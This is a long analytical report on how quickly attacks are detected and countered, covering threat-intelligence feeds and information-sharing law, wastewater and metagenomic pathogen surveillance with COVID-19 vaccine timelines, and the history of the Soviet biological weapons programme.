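Most attacks spread more slowly than Slammer, so one victim's discovery can help targets that the attacker has not reached yet. Suppose a hospital notices that an unfamiliar program is sending patient records to a server abroad. Its technicians work out how the program got in and what it did. They look for a trace that other hospitals could recognise, such as the server's address, and pass it on. Every hospital that receives the address can block it and search its own network logs for it.

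Security specialists call such a trace an *indicator of compromise*, a sign that an attacker may have got into a machine or network. Common indicators are network addresses, website names and file hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents and used to identify the file. A *signature* is a pattern that a detection program searches for, such as a sequence of bytes that appears in every copy of a worm. *Behavioural detection* looks at what a program or user does, so it can flag a program that starts encrypting every document on a computer even if nobody has seen that program before.

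Extracting a good indicator takes care, because a report on a break-in also mentions harmless files and addresses. Froudakis, Avgetidis and colleagues (2025) explain in *Uncovering Reliable Indicators* that automated tools often pick these up too. Their system uses the surrounding text to judge each candidate. In a test with only six analysts, it cut their work by 43 per cent compared with labelling by hand.

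Many industries pass on indicators through information sharing and analysis centres, non-profit groups whose members warn one another. Companies and volunteers also publish continually updated lists of indicators, known as feeds. According to *DisCTI* (2026), working out which warnings matter to whom still takes a lot of manual effort.

### What an attacker can replace

If a shopkeeper warns the neighbours about a thief in a red coat, the warning works only until the thief changes coats. If the warning also describes how the thief distracts the staff, the thief has to learn a new trick. In 2013 the security specialist David Bianco applied the same principle to computer attacks in his "pyramid of pain", which ranks the traces of an attack by how much trouble it causes the attacker when defenders block them.

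| Trace, from the bottom of the pyramid to the top | Bianco's word for replacing it | What the attacker has to do |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | Trivial | Change any part of the file |
| Network address | Easy | Rent or hijack another machine |
| Website name | Simple | Register a new name |
| Marks left on a machine or in its traffic | Annoying | Find out what gives the attack away and rewrite it |
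| Tool | Challenging | Build or buy another and learn to use it |
| Habitual way of operating | Tough | Retrain, or give up |

The pyramid is a practitioner's rule of thumb, not a measured law, and attackers don't always replace what is easy to replace. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared feeds from 2016 and 2018 and found that, on three lists of addresses linked to malicious software, more than 40 per cent of the 2018 entries had already been there in 2016. Some attackers may have kept using the same addresses, but the lists' maintainers may also have left dead entries in place. That seems likely for one list, which kept over 99 per cent of its addresses throughout the eight-month study.

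Old entries can do harm, because an attacker's old address may be reassigned to an innocent customer, whom defenders then block. *Investigating the Temporal Dynamics of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2024) cites a survey in which 46 per cent of users were unhappy that expired indicators stayed on their feeds. A file's hash doesn't have this problem, since a malicious file stays malicious, but the hash no longer matches once the attacker alters the file.

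Knowledge of an attacker's habits lasts longer but is harder to use. System administrators also copy files and log in at night, so detecting attackers by their behaviour can raise many false alarms. Habits also don't always identify a particular group. *Kitten or Panda?* (2025) notes that some groups may be distinguishable only by a combination of common behaviours, and that the more behaviours defenders need to see, the more likely they are to fail to identify the group.

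### How much the feeds catch

Li and colleagues tested how well sharing works by collecting 47 feeds of network addresses and 8 of file hashes, mostly between December 2017 and July 2018. The feeds overlapped little. Of the addresses that scan the internet for weak machines, 73 per cent appeared on only one feed. For addresses linked to spam, malicious software, hijacked machines and exploits, the share was over 97 per cent.

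To measure coverage, they needed a list of attackers that did not come from the feeds, so they used a "network telescope", a block of more than 16 million mostly unused addresses. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to contact these, so a machine that contacts many of them is probably scanning. In three months the telescope recorded 20.7 million scanning addresses, and all the scanning feeds together contained less than 2 per cent of them. Even for machines that had scanned more than 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day, coverage was only about 10 per cent. Most feeds listed a typical scanner one to three days after the telescope first saw it.

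Twenty-one of the 47 feeds also mistakenly listed addresses belonging to popular websites, such as GitHub and Dropbox, so a company that automatically blocked everything on its feeds could have cut its staff off from sites they used.

Even expensive threat intelligence feeds have gaps in coverage. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared the feeds of two leading vendors, in a market where high-end vendors charged roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. For the 22 groups of attackers that both vendors claimed to track, on average only 2.5 to 4.0 per cent of the indicators appeared in both feeds, depending on the type of indicator. When both vendors listed the same indicator, one listed it on average more than a month after the other, though this average is based on only 44 indicators.

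Bouwman and colleagues quote Vincenzo Iozzo of CrowdStrike, who said that after detection on one machine, "all of your offensive infrastructure has to be scrapped." The small overlap between the two vendors' findings makes his claim hard to believe as a general rule, because customers of one vendor learned very little from the other's discoveries. But the overlap would also be small if attackers abandoned each address as soon as one vendor found it, since the other vendor would never see it. The two vendors may also have defined the groups differently, and the comparison left out one vendor's separate bulk feed.

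Customers seemed less troubled by gaps than researchers had expected. In 14 interviews, Bouwman and colleagues found that customers mostly wanted to save their analysts' time. They liked small, carefully chosen feeds with few false alarms, even though a small feed may miss more attacks.

More recent studies also find little overlap. *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (2025) checked two lists of dangerous websites against a week of real traffic and found that they had no matches in common. *A Multi-Cloud View of Internet Background Radiation* (2026) partly explains this. Three network telescopes in different parts of the internet recorded largely different scanners over about two weeks, so feeds that collect data from different places will list different addresses. The single telescope that Li and colleagues used therefore could not have recorded every scanner.

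Coverage looks much better for some threats. *BotScan* (2026) identified 382 live addresses belonging to networks of hijacked devices and checked them against three services. VirusTotal, which combines the verdicts of many security companies, flagged 79 per cent, URLhaus 70 per cent and IBM X-Force 21 per cent. VirusTotal's figure is generous, because it counts an address if even one company flagged it. Still, defenders probably put more effort into finding these addresses than into listing every machine that scans the internet.

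*A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (Emeksiz, Khatiwala and colleagues, 2026) reports an even higher figure, with two types of public source together covering 92.6 per cent of 54 attacks on services such as power and health care. But the study included only attacks for which some public signal had appeared by the day of the attack, and it also counted signals that came afterwards. The figure therefore doesn't show how often a power company would get a warning in time.

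Delays in listing vary just as widely. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) compared lists of websites that trick people into giving away passwords. One list, PhishTank, typically added a site about four days after the list that was usually first, but its average delay was 168 days because some sites took far longer.

Sharing can nevertheless reveal attacks that existing defences have missed. In *Helping hands*, Bouwman and Le Pochat studied a volunteer community that shared the names of dangerous websites during the COVID-19 pandemic. Other detection systems had already flagged 58.4 per cent of the names on its list, but only 25.1 per cent of those connected with COVID-19, so the volunteers added most where the threat was new.

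### Reasons to keep quiet

A company that has suffered a break-in may prefer to tell nobody. Customers may leave if they hear about it, and sharing the details could lead to a lawsuit or reveal private data. The company also pays for the analysis while its competitors benefit, so each company would rather receive warnings than send them.

Keeping a warning secret can also keep it useful for longer, because an attacker who reads a public feed learns which addresses to abandon. Commercial vendors therefore vet their customers, and their licences forbid passing the data on. A warning that reaches more defenders may protect more of them but stop working sooner.

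In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 deals mainly with the legal risks of sharing. It makes sharing voluntary and shields companies that follow its rules from liability. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) adds that it exempts such sharing from antitrust law and keeps commercial information given to the government confidential. Under the Act, the Department of Homeland Security gave companies 12 million indicators and defensive measures in 2020, up from 300,000 in 2017, according to WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set To Expire* (2025). Those numbers don't show how many attacks the indicators stopped.

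The Act was still in force in late November 2026 but was due to expire on 11 December. Its original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025, and it lapsed during the government shutdown that followed. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* reports that it was then extended to 30 January 2026. After another short lapse, President Trump signed a renewal on 3 February that lasted until 30 September, and a stopgap budget extended it to 11 December. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) still gave that expiry date on 23 November.

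The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035, as MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports. But Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the bill's future uncertain. According to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), the main obstacle to a long renewal is Senator Rand Paul, who wants the law to address free speech.

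The first lapse seems to have had little effect on sharing, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September*. But it is a weak test of whether the Act matters, because companies could reasonably expect Congress to restore it. A separate rule is expected to take effect in early 2027 and require many companies in critical industries to report a serious incident to the government within 72 hours, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*. That would make it harder for companies to benefit from others' reports without sending their own, but officials would still have to turn the reports into useful warnings.

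### A thousand targets

A simple calculation shows how much sharing warnings could matter to an attacker's plans. Suppose an attacker uses one method against 1,000 organisations, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of noticing the attack. The first to notice immediately warns the rest, which protects them completely.

If the attacker hits the targets one at a time, the chance that the first detection comes at attack number *k* is 0.98^(k−1) × 0.02. On average, the first detection comes at attack 50 (1/0.02), and the warning then protects the other 950 targets. One attacker in ten will get through 114 targets unnoticed, but the chance of getting through all 1,000 is about 1 in 600 million.

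If the attacker hits all 1,000 targets at the same moment, about 20 of them notice, but too late to warn the others. The attacker reaches twenty times as many targets as it would by going one at a time, which gives it an incentive to strike them all at once.

The table gives the number of targets the attacker reaches before a warning protects them. It shows how the incentive shrinks when sharing works less well.

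| Pace of the attack | What happens after the first detection | Expected targets reached |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | The warning protects everyone else at once | 50 |
| 10 a day | The warning takes 3 days | 80 |
| 10 a day | The warning takes 30 days | 350 |
| One at a time | Only half of the others act on the warning | 525 |
| All at once | The warning comes too late for everyone | 1,000 |

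The advantage of attacking everyone at once is much smaller when defenders take a month to warn one another than when they do so instantly. Better sharing of warnings protects more people from an attacker who spreads attacks out over time, but it also gives the attacker more reason to strike everywhere at once.

The calculation assumes that each target has its own chance of noticing. If all 1,000 rely on the same detection software, it may detect the method at every target or at none. If the chance of detection is 2 per cent, each target is as likely to notice as before, but the patient attacker now reaches 980 targets on average and has almost no reason to hurry. The small overlap between feeds helps here, because defenders who watch from different places are less likely to miss the same attacks.

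Whether the attacker needs to strike every target at once also depends on what a detection reveals. Attacking all 1,000 targets in turn would lead to about 20 detections. If each resulting warning contains only a network address, the attacker can rent 20 new addresses and continue. If each detection exposes a zero-day, the attacker needs about 20 more zero-days to finish, and attacking all the targets at once may be better.

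## How quickly would a new pathogen be detected and countered?

A hospital warned about a software flaw can install the patch and be safe from that exploit the same day. If the warning is about a new virus, the hospital can isolate its patients and protect its staff, but people who caught the virus last week are already passing it on, without any further effort from whoever started the outbreak. Once the pathogen is recognised, developing tests, drugs and vaccines can still take anything from weeks to decades.

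A pathogen therefore loses its power slowly, and sooner in some places than in others. Researchers identified HIV in 1983, and drugs now control it, but there is still no vaccine. Measles has had a cheap and effective vaccine since the 1960s and still spreads wherever too few people are vaccinated. The third premise of the single-blow argument, that countermeasures arrive before the attacker has won, is less certain for a pathogen than for an exploit. Whether it holds depends on how early someone notices the outbreak and how much it grows before countermeasures arrive.

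### Doctors and laboratory tests

Doctors usually notice a new disease when several patients have the same severe illness and standard tests can't explain it. They can do this without knowing what to look for, but only once people are ill enough to seek help. An illness that resembles influenza may not stand out in midwinter, and one that takes years to develop can spread widely before doctors notice it. American doctors first described AIDS in June 1981, when HIV had probably been spreading in the country for about a decade. The delay for COVID-19 was about three to four weeks.

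Laboratories mostly test for infections with PCR (polymerase chain reaction), which copies a chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough of it to detect. PCR is fast enough that an American programme testing arriving air travellers reported results within 24 to 48 hours, while whole genomes took up to 10 days, according to *Leveraging a Strategic Public–Private Partnership to Launch an Airport-Based Pathogen Monitoring Program*. But a PCR test detects only the genetic material it was designed to find, so a new virus may first appear as a run of negative results from people who are plainly ill. In *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics*, Grimm proposes that American laboratories routinely examine such samples more closely.

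### Sewage and aircraft

Sewage carries traces of viruses from people who have not seen a doctor, including some who feel well. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run a national network for testing it since 2020. *Progress and Expansion of the National Wastewater Surveillance System, United States, 2020–2024* (Mark-Carew, Bias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the network had 1,871 sites in 2024, serving 45 per cent of the population. Laboratories typically tested a sample two days after collection, and the result reached the CDC's database seven days after collection, half as long as it took in 2022.

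Sewage can give early warning of a known disease. In Houston, sewage showed measles before anyone had reported a case, according to *U.S. Genomic Surveillance* (Adalja, Cicero and colleagues, 2026). In Belgium, the amount of coronavirus in sewage rose up to a week before reported cases did, according to *Sequencing the wastewater virome*. A seven-day reporting delay would eliminate that lead.

Waste from aircraft toilets could reveal an outbreak in another country. *Feasibility of wastewater-based detection of emergent pandemics through a global network* (Jin, Dickens and colleagues, 2024) modelled 20 major airports testing every arriving flight from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The airports would have had a 0.9 per cent chance of finding the virus by 30 December 2019, when Chinese health authorities received reports of unexplained pneumonia, so doctors would almost certainly have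 detected the outbreak first. The chance reached about 25 per cent by 13 January and 93 per cent by 22 January, the day before the authorities locked down Wuhan.

The model overstates the airports' chances of detecting the virus by assuming they have a working test from the first day, although nobody could have designed a PCR test before seeing the genome. But its growth rate implies fewer than 100 infections by 30 December, while investigators later identified 174 people who had fallen ill in Wuhan that month. With more infected people travelling, the airports' chances would have been several times higher, though probably still well below 50%.

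Where an outbreak starts matters even more. *Pandemic monitoring with global aircraft-based wastewater surveillance networks* (St-Onge, Davis et al., 2025) simulates a virus that begins with 20 infected people and doubles roughly every three and a half days, assuming that 20 airports test about half of their international arrivals. The airports detect an outbreak in Geneva after 14 days on average, but one in Kalemie, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, after 66, because few people fly from there. A test that catches half as many infected travellers delays detection by only about three and a half days, because twice as many infected people are flying by then.

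Aircraft testing can also find a new variant later than patient testing does. *A bilateral US-UK airplane wastewater monitoring pilot* describes a trial on flights between the United States and Britain that first detected the new coronavirus variant XEC on 17 September 2024, in waste from a British flight. An American laboratory had already found XEC in a patient in Virginia in July. The aircraft result still came about a month before XEC made up more than 5 per cent of the virus in American sewage.

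### Reading everything in a sample

*Metagenomic sequencing* means reading all the genetic material in a sample without choosing a target first, so it can find a virus that nobody has seen before. A computer compares the fragments with known genomes and flags the ones that need a closer look. A virus makes up a tiny share of the genetic material in sewage, so a laboratory has to read an enormous number of fragments to find it.

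The best-documented estimates of how many come from the Nucleic Acid Observatory, an American research group now called SecureBio Detection. Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, combined sequencing data from earlier sewage studies with estimates of how many local people had each virus. Let *r* be the virus's share of all fragments in a week when 1 per cent of the population catches it, and assume that the share rises and falls in proportion to new infections. If a laboratory reads *n* fragments a week, then by the time a fraction *c* of the population has caught the virus, it will have read about *n* × *r* × *c*/0.01 viral fragments. If detection takes 100 viral fragments, the laboratory needs:

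n = 1/(r × c)

For the COVID-19 virus, *r* ranged from about 4 in ten billion to 2.4 in ten million, depending on the study. Detecting the virus before 1 per cent of the population has caught it requires sequencing about 420 million fragments a week at the higher value and about 260 billion at the lower. Detecting it before 0.01 per cent have caught it, or 100 people in a city of a million, requires a hundred times as many. The table gives the resulting cost of processing and sequencing samples from one site for a year.

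| Virus and target | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to norovirus, before 1% have caught it | $52,200 | $141,000 |
| Similar to norovirus, before 0.01% | $141,000 | $5.9 million |
| Similar to the COVID-19 virus, before 1% | $144,000 | $11.8 million |
| Similar to the COVID-19 virus, before 0.01% | $2 million | More than $1 billion |

Norovirus, a stomach bug, is cheaper to find because infected people shed so much of it into the sewers. The wide range for a single virus probably reflects differences in sewers and laboratory methods. Laboratories can cut the cost by first isolating material from a list of chosen viruses. For the COVID-19 virus, this reduced the cost of meeting the 0.01 per cent target to between $69,100 and $287,000, but it helps much less with viruses not on the list.

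Sequencing has become cheaper since those studies. The Nucleic Acid Observatory (NAO) put the price at under $1,000 per billion fragments, an eighth of what it had estimated two years before. But it calculated that three runs a week on one of the largest sequencing machines would still typically be needed to find a virus that sheds like influenza A before about 2 per cent of people had caught it, or 20,000 people in a city of a million.

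Grimm's estimates for a proposed system in the United States are more optimistic. His simulations suggest that nasal swabs at 20 American airports could detect a new respiratory virus before 0.015 per cent of air travellers had caught it, and that testing aircraft waste at six airports would detect one before 0.04 per cent had caught it. The swabs would cost $44 million a year and the waste testing $10 million. These percentages cover only air travellers, who may catch a virus from abroad earlier than the general population does, or much later if it starts in a place like Kalemie.

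The model by Grimm and colleagues counts a virus as detected once enough fragments have been read. It leaves out the time a sample takes to pass through the system, which SecureBio says is now 14 days. If infections double every five days, a virus that had reached 1 per cent of a city when the decisive sample was taken would reach about 7 per cent by the time the result came back. With SecureBio's target of three days, it would reach about 1.5 per cent.

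Some field results are encouraging. SecureBio (2026) reports that its network detected measles from a single infected person in sewage from more than a million people, and once got a measles result to local officials in seven days. But SecureBio acknowledges that nobody knows how many measles cases the network missed, so these findings don't give a detection rate.

### Coverage and money in 2026

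The American programmes that look for listed pathogens cover far more people than those that could find an unknown one. *Early Detection and Surveillance of the SARS-CoV-2 Variant BA.3.2* reports about 1,300 sites in the CDC's wastewater network in early 2026, and another 150 in a separate network, WastewaterSCAN. The largest public metagenomic effort is CASPER, the network to which SecureBio belongs. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) describes samples from 27 sites in nine states, serving 13 million people, about 4 per cent of Americans. SecureBio had also collected more than 16,000 nasal swabs in Boston by March 2026. Outside the United States, Blueprint Biosecurity lists Britain's mSCAPE and the EU Wastewater Observatory among the main programmes.

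Federal funding for pathogen surveillance is shrinking. According to Adalja and colleagues, the CDC spent about $360 million a year on genomic surveillance in budget years 2020 to 2025, mostly from emergency COVID-19 funds. The CDC received $155 million for 2026, and the president has requested $70 million for 2027. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM 2026) asked Congress for at least $120 million for the wastewater surveillance network alone, and warned that the country could lose the network after 30 September. The CDC has also requested money for Biothreat Radar, a new programme that would include metagenomic sequencing at ports of entry.

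Private donors pay for much of the work on unknown pathogens. The OpenAI Foundation has given SecureBio $17.2 million to cut its delay to three days and to sample more widely. Adalja and colleagues suggest that the government could do metagenomic testing nationally fairly cheaply, because a programme in Houston pays as little as $500 a sample. At that price, two samples a week from each of 1,000 sewer systems would cost $52 million a year. They don't estimate how small an outbreak this would catch. The $1,000 a week for each system would buy roughly a billion fragments at the NAO's price. Only the most favourable of the three studies behind the cost estimates implies that this would find a virus like COVID-19 before 1 per cent of people had caught it.

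### From the first cases to the vaccines

COVID-19 is the best-measured case of how long the response to a new pathogen takes.

| Date | Event | Days after publication of the genome |
|---|---|---|
| Early December 2019 | The first known patients fall ill | About −35 |
| 30 December 2019 | Reports of unexplained pneumonia reach national authorities | −12 |
| 11 January 2020 | Scientists publish the genome | 0 |
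| 23 January 2020 | The authorities lock down Wuhan | 12 |
| 16 March 2020 | A volunteer in Seattle receives the first trial dose of Moderna's vaccine | 65 |
| 2 December 2020 | Britain authorises the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine | 326 |
| 20 March 2021 | Half of British adults have had a first dose | 434 |
| Early November 2021 | Half of the world's people have had a first dose | About 660 |

Russia registered its own vaccine in August 2020, before completing a large trial. Britain was the first country to authorise a vaccine that a large trial had shown to work.

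Designing the vaccine took very little of this time. Moderna and American government scientists settled on a design two days after the genome was published. Testing whether the vaccines were safe and effective, and making enough of them, took most of the year. The large trials of the Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech vaccines began only on 27 July.

Even the quick design relied on years of research on two related viruses, SARS and MERS, so scientists already knew which protein a vaccine should target. A vaccine for a virus from an unfamiliar family could take far longer than 326 days, as the long search for an HIV vaccine shows.

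The vaccines also reached people unevenly. By November 2021 half the world had received a first dose, but only about 4 per cent of people in low-income countries had. Later that month scientists in southern Africa identified the Omicron variant, which infected many vaccinated people, although the vaccines still gave good protection against severe illness. By then most people had some immunity from vaccination or infection, so releasing the original virus again would have done much less harm. The virus had lost most of its power, but only after nearly two years and millions of deaths.

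### The hundred-day goal

In June 2021 the G7 leaders backed the 100 Days Mission, a plan to have safe and effective vaccines, tests and treatments ready within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. If scientists had managed that after the publication of the COVID-19 genome, a vaccine would have been ready on 20 April 2020. The world had counted about 170,000 deaths by that date, compared with about 1.5 million by the day Britain authorised its first COVID-19 vaccine.

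Vaccinating people takes time even after a vaccine is ready. Britain needed 108 days after authorisation to give half its adults a first dose, so at the same pace, reaching that point would have taken about 208 days even with a vaccine ready in 100. The 100 days also start only when somebody recognises the threat, and COVID-19 had been spreading for at least a month before scientists published its genome.

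Progress towards the goal has been mixed. The secretariat that reports on the mission each year has repeatedly found that treatments and tests lag behind vaccines. Health workers can now start a vaccine trial very quickly if a candidate already exists. In early 2025, Uganda began one four days after declaring an outbreak of Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola. Starting a trial would be far harder for an unknown virus with no candidate vaccine in storage.

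American funding is also a weak point. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, the type that Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech had produced so quickly. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* reports that BARDA, the agency that pays for emergency vaccines and drugs, has $1.8 billion for 2026, while the agencies estimate that it needs $13.7 billion for 2027.

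### What ten days are worth

Suppose that 1,000 people are infected when health officials detect a new virus, that the number infected doubles every five days, and that a vaccine arrives 100 days after detection. The number would double 20 times before the vaccine arrived, growing about a million-fold, to about a billion people infected at the same time. In reality the outbreak would slow earlier as the virus ran out of people to infect, but the vaccine would still come too late for most people.

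The result is very different if officials can slow the virus's spread as soon as they detect it. The table also shows what happens if they detect the virus ten days earlier, when only 250 people are infected, and the vaccine still takes 100 days.

| Doubling time after detection | Doublings in 100 days | Infected when the vaccine arrives, if detected at 1,000 | The same, if detected at 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
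| 5 days (no slowing) | 20 | 1 billion | 260 million |
| 10 days | 10 | 1 million | 256,000 |
| 20 days | 5 | 32,000 | 8,000 |

Detecting the virus ten days earlier cuts the number infected by three quarters in every row. Developing the vaccine ten days faster has the same effect if the virus still doubles every five days after detection, but if it doubles every 20 days, the cut is less than a third. A day saved before detection prevents more infections because the outbreak is still growing at its full rate.

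This advantage disappears if officials wait. In Wuhan, 24 days passed between the reports of 30 December and the lockdown. If infections double every five days, a delay that long multiplies them by 28. Infections also multiply while a vaccine is being developed. If that takes 326 days, as it did for COVID-19, even infections that double only every 20 days grow from 1,000 to 81 million.

### Masks, isolation and clean air

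Isolating the sick, quarantining their contacts, wearing masks, improving ventilation and keeping people apart all slow an outbreak, even without a vaccine. None of these measures requires sequencing the virus's genome or designing a test for it. Knowing how the disease spreads does help, since a mask protects against a virus in the air but not against one in the drinking water.

Such measures can end an outbreak by themselves, as they did with SARS in 2003. The disease spread to more than two dozen countries, infected about 8,000 people and killed 774. Hospitals began isolating patients before anyone had identified the virus, and the outbreak was over by July, without a vaccine. SARS was easier to stop than COVID-19 because people mostly passed it on after they were clearly ill.

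Measures against one virus can also stop another. Grimm and colleagues wanted to include RSV, a common virus that causes coughs and colds, in their sewage study, but had to leave it out because precautions against COVID-19 had almost eliminated it when the samples were taken.

New Zealand used closed borders, lockdowns and quarantine to keep COVID-19 rare until its people had been vaccinated. It recorded only about 50 deaths from the disease by the end of 2021, when roughly nine in ten people aged 12 or over had received two doses. A remote island country can close its borders more easily than most. Long closures also deprive people of income and schooling, and many stop complying. Nurses, power engineers and food suppliers have to keep working even during lockdowns.

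Governments can buy masks and air filters before an outbreak. After the chlorine attack at Ypres, the Allies needed months to design good masks and make enough of them. A country that already stores reusable respirators for its essential workers only has to hand them out. Those workers would then have some protection from the first week, even against a pathogen that no doctor had seen before.

### Can a genome show engineering?

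Scientists can sometimes tell from a pathogen's genome that human activity has shaped it. They compare the genome with those of the pathogen's relatives and look for features that natural change is unlikely to explain. SecureBio found a mumps virus downstream of an international airport that exactly matched a vaccine strain used outside the United States. The strain came from a laboratory, but the likely explanation was harmless: someone had flown in shortly after being vaccinated.

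A genome can also reveal human involvement even if nobody engineered the virus. The influenza virus that spread around the world in 1977 was so similar to strains from about 1950 that most experts think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Viruses mutate as they spread, so one that had been circulating naturally since then would have changed much more.

People can release a natural pathogen on purpose or by accident, so finding no sign of engineering does not settle where an outbreak came from. Most American intelligence agencies concluded that nobody had engineered the COVID-19 virus, but they still disagree about whether the pandemic began with an infected animal or a laboratory accident.

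The anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 contained an ordinary laboratory strain. The FBI used small genetic differences to link the spores to a flask at an army laboratory, but a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove the spores' origin. The government took nearly seven years to name a suspect, but doctors could treat the victims without knowing who had sent the letters.

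## What did the Soviet effort to defeat vaccines and antibiotics achieve?

A country that stores vaccines and drugs before an outbreak can respond faster, but an enemy can find out what it has stored and design a weapon to resist them. From the early 1970s, the Soviet Union ran a secret programme to develop biological weapons that existing vaccines and antibiotics would not stop. This is the best-documented attempt by any state to keep a weapon effective against known countermeasures. Soviet scientists produced some altered strains in the laboratory, but in 1990 the stockpile still consisted of unmodified ones. It is unclear how much further the military got, because Russia keeps the archives closed.

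### A civilian front

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since about 1928. In July 1969 Britain proposed a treaty to ban such weapons, and that November the United States gave up its own programme. According to Leitenberg's *Op-Ed*, the British draft also banned research and provided for inspections, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention let states study dangerous diseases and gave other states no right to inspect their laboratories.

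The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, months after the Central Committee of its Communist Party had approved a huge expansion of the biological weapons programme. The Convention took effect on 26 March 1975, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, and NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* says the Soviet Union violated it for more than fifteen years.

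Western medicine was only part of the reason for the expansion. Stalin's government had ruined Soviet genetics by imposing a political doctrine on it, and biologists also needed money to catch up with the West, which the armed forces had in plenty. According to *Book Review / The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Ludgate, 2012), the scientist Yury Ovchinnikov persuaded the Ministry of Defence that biotechnology could give it a potent weapon. The ministry paid for the research, and many biologists ended up doing military work, some without knowing it.

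Much of this work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that the government set up in 1973–74. It was supposedly a civilian organisation that made medicines and vaccines, but its senior officials held military rank and military scientists did much of the offensive research. Vaccine research was a convincing cover because a laboratory that develops vaccines has good reasons to keep dangerous microbes.

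Biopreparat was one of four main parts of the programme. The others belonged to the ministries of defence, agriculture and health. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities in all, while Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts nearly 50 under civilian cover and another five under the Ministry of Defence.

According to Leitenberg, the Soviet programme aimed to make microbes more harmful and hardier, and to get them past an opponent's vaccines, antibiotics and detection systems. The American programme had pursued the same aims before 1969 by selecting among natural strains. After 1972, Soviet scientists hoped to achieve them with genetic engineering, then a new technique.

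### Three insiders and a history

Western governments knew little about Biopreparat until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. He described a programme about ten times larger than Western intelligence agencies had suspected. Kanatjan Alibekov, the organisation's second-ranking scientist, left for the United States in 1992 and took the name Ken Alibek. A third insider, Igor Domaradsky, stayed in Russia and wrote about his work.

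All three had worked in the civilian part of the programme. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) explains that even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about the highest-level decisions. They learned some of what they knew about the military side from military colleagues, at work or in relaxed moments. Managers are therefore much better sources on the institutes they ran than on how generals planned to use the institutes' products.

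Alibek also had a commercial interest in the subject. The Los Angeles Times article *Selling the threat of bioterrorism* reports that he was raising money for a factory whose drugs he hoped to sell to the American emergency stockpile, while warning that a biological attack could kill "hundreds of millions, if not billions" of people. This is a reason to look for a second witness to what he says about the 1980s, though it does not make his testimony false.

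The most thorough attempt to check these accounts is *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program: A History*, which Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas published in 2012 with Jens Kuhn. They interviewed many other former employees, most of them anonymous because Russian law forbids discussing Soviet state secrets. They also used documents, memoirs and Russian press reports. But they depended heavily on people from Biopreparat, whose accounts could agree simply because they had all heard the same rumour.

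The table compares some of the main claims with the other evidence.

| Claim | Main witness | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat's civilian institutes worked on weapons. | Pasechnik, in 1989 | Alibek, other former staff and Soviet documents confirm it. The Russian government admitted in 1992 that the weapons programme had existed. |
| Biopreparat employed at least 30,000 people. | Alibek | Later accounts give 30,000 to 40,000. Pasechnik is reported to have spoken of several thousand scientists and technicians, which may leave out factory workers and other staff. |
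| The Soviet Union had biological warheads for intercontinental missiles. | Alibek | Leitenberg and Zilinskas found no evidence of one. |
| The Red Army used a disease as a weapon near Stalingrad in 1942. | Alibek, who inferred it decades later | Historians who have studied the outbreak think it probably arose naturally, in wartime conditions that favour disease. |

The last two claims rest essentially on Alibek. The missile claim matters most for strategy, because without such a warhead the Soviet weapons that historians know about could not have reached the American mainland. Leitenberg concludes that they must have been meant for Europe and its surroundings.

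### What reached the stockpile

Former scientists agree that Biopreparat's laboratories created strains that resisted several antibiotics, and some with other new properties. By 1990, according to Leitenberg, the Soviet Union had proof-tested 13 agents and delivery systems, but its stockpile still contained no genetically modified strains. After nearly two decades of work, the armed forces apparently had no stocks of the weapon the expansion was meant to provide.

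One explanation is that the work was harder than its sponsors expected. Carus's review *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2014) points out that living organisms often gain or lose traits unexpectedly, but a weapon has to be predictable. Soviet biologists also began far behind their Western colleagues. The political scientist Gregory Koblentz writes on Rorotoko, a website where scholars introduce their books, that the Soviet Union collapsed before it could achieve much of what it wanted from biotechnology.

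The stockpile may understate what the programme could have done in a war, since Soviet plans relied on factories that would start production only when a major war seemed likely. Carus also finds it hard to believe that such a massive programme achieved so little militarily. Leitenberg and Zilinskas could describe only two weapons and found hardly anything about how the armed forces meant to use them. For some projects, they learned only the code names. These projects may have failed or may still be secret. The size of the budget doesn't show which, because governments also spend large sums on weapons that never work.

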